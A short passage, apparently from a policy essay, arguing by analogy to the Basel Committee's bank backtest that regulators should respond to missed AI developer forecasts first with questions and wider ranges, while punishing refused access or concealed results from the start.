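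Developers can also fairly object that a few misses prove little. The Basel Committee faced a similar objection when it designed its backtest, and concluded that the framework balanced the test's limits against the need for incentives. The case for sanctions is weaker in AI, where a scorer may have five independent outcomes instead of 250. So in the first years, a miss should lead to questions and a wider range, and a company should lose the use of its own forecast only after a long or very bad record. The regulator doesn't need a statistical test to show that a company refused access or concealed a result, so it can punish either from the start.
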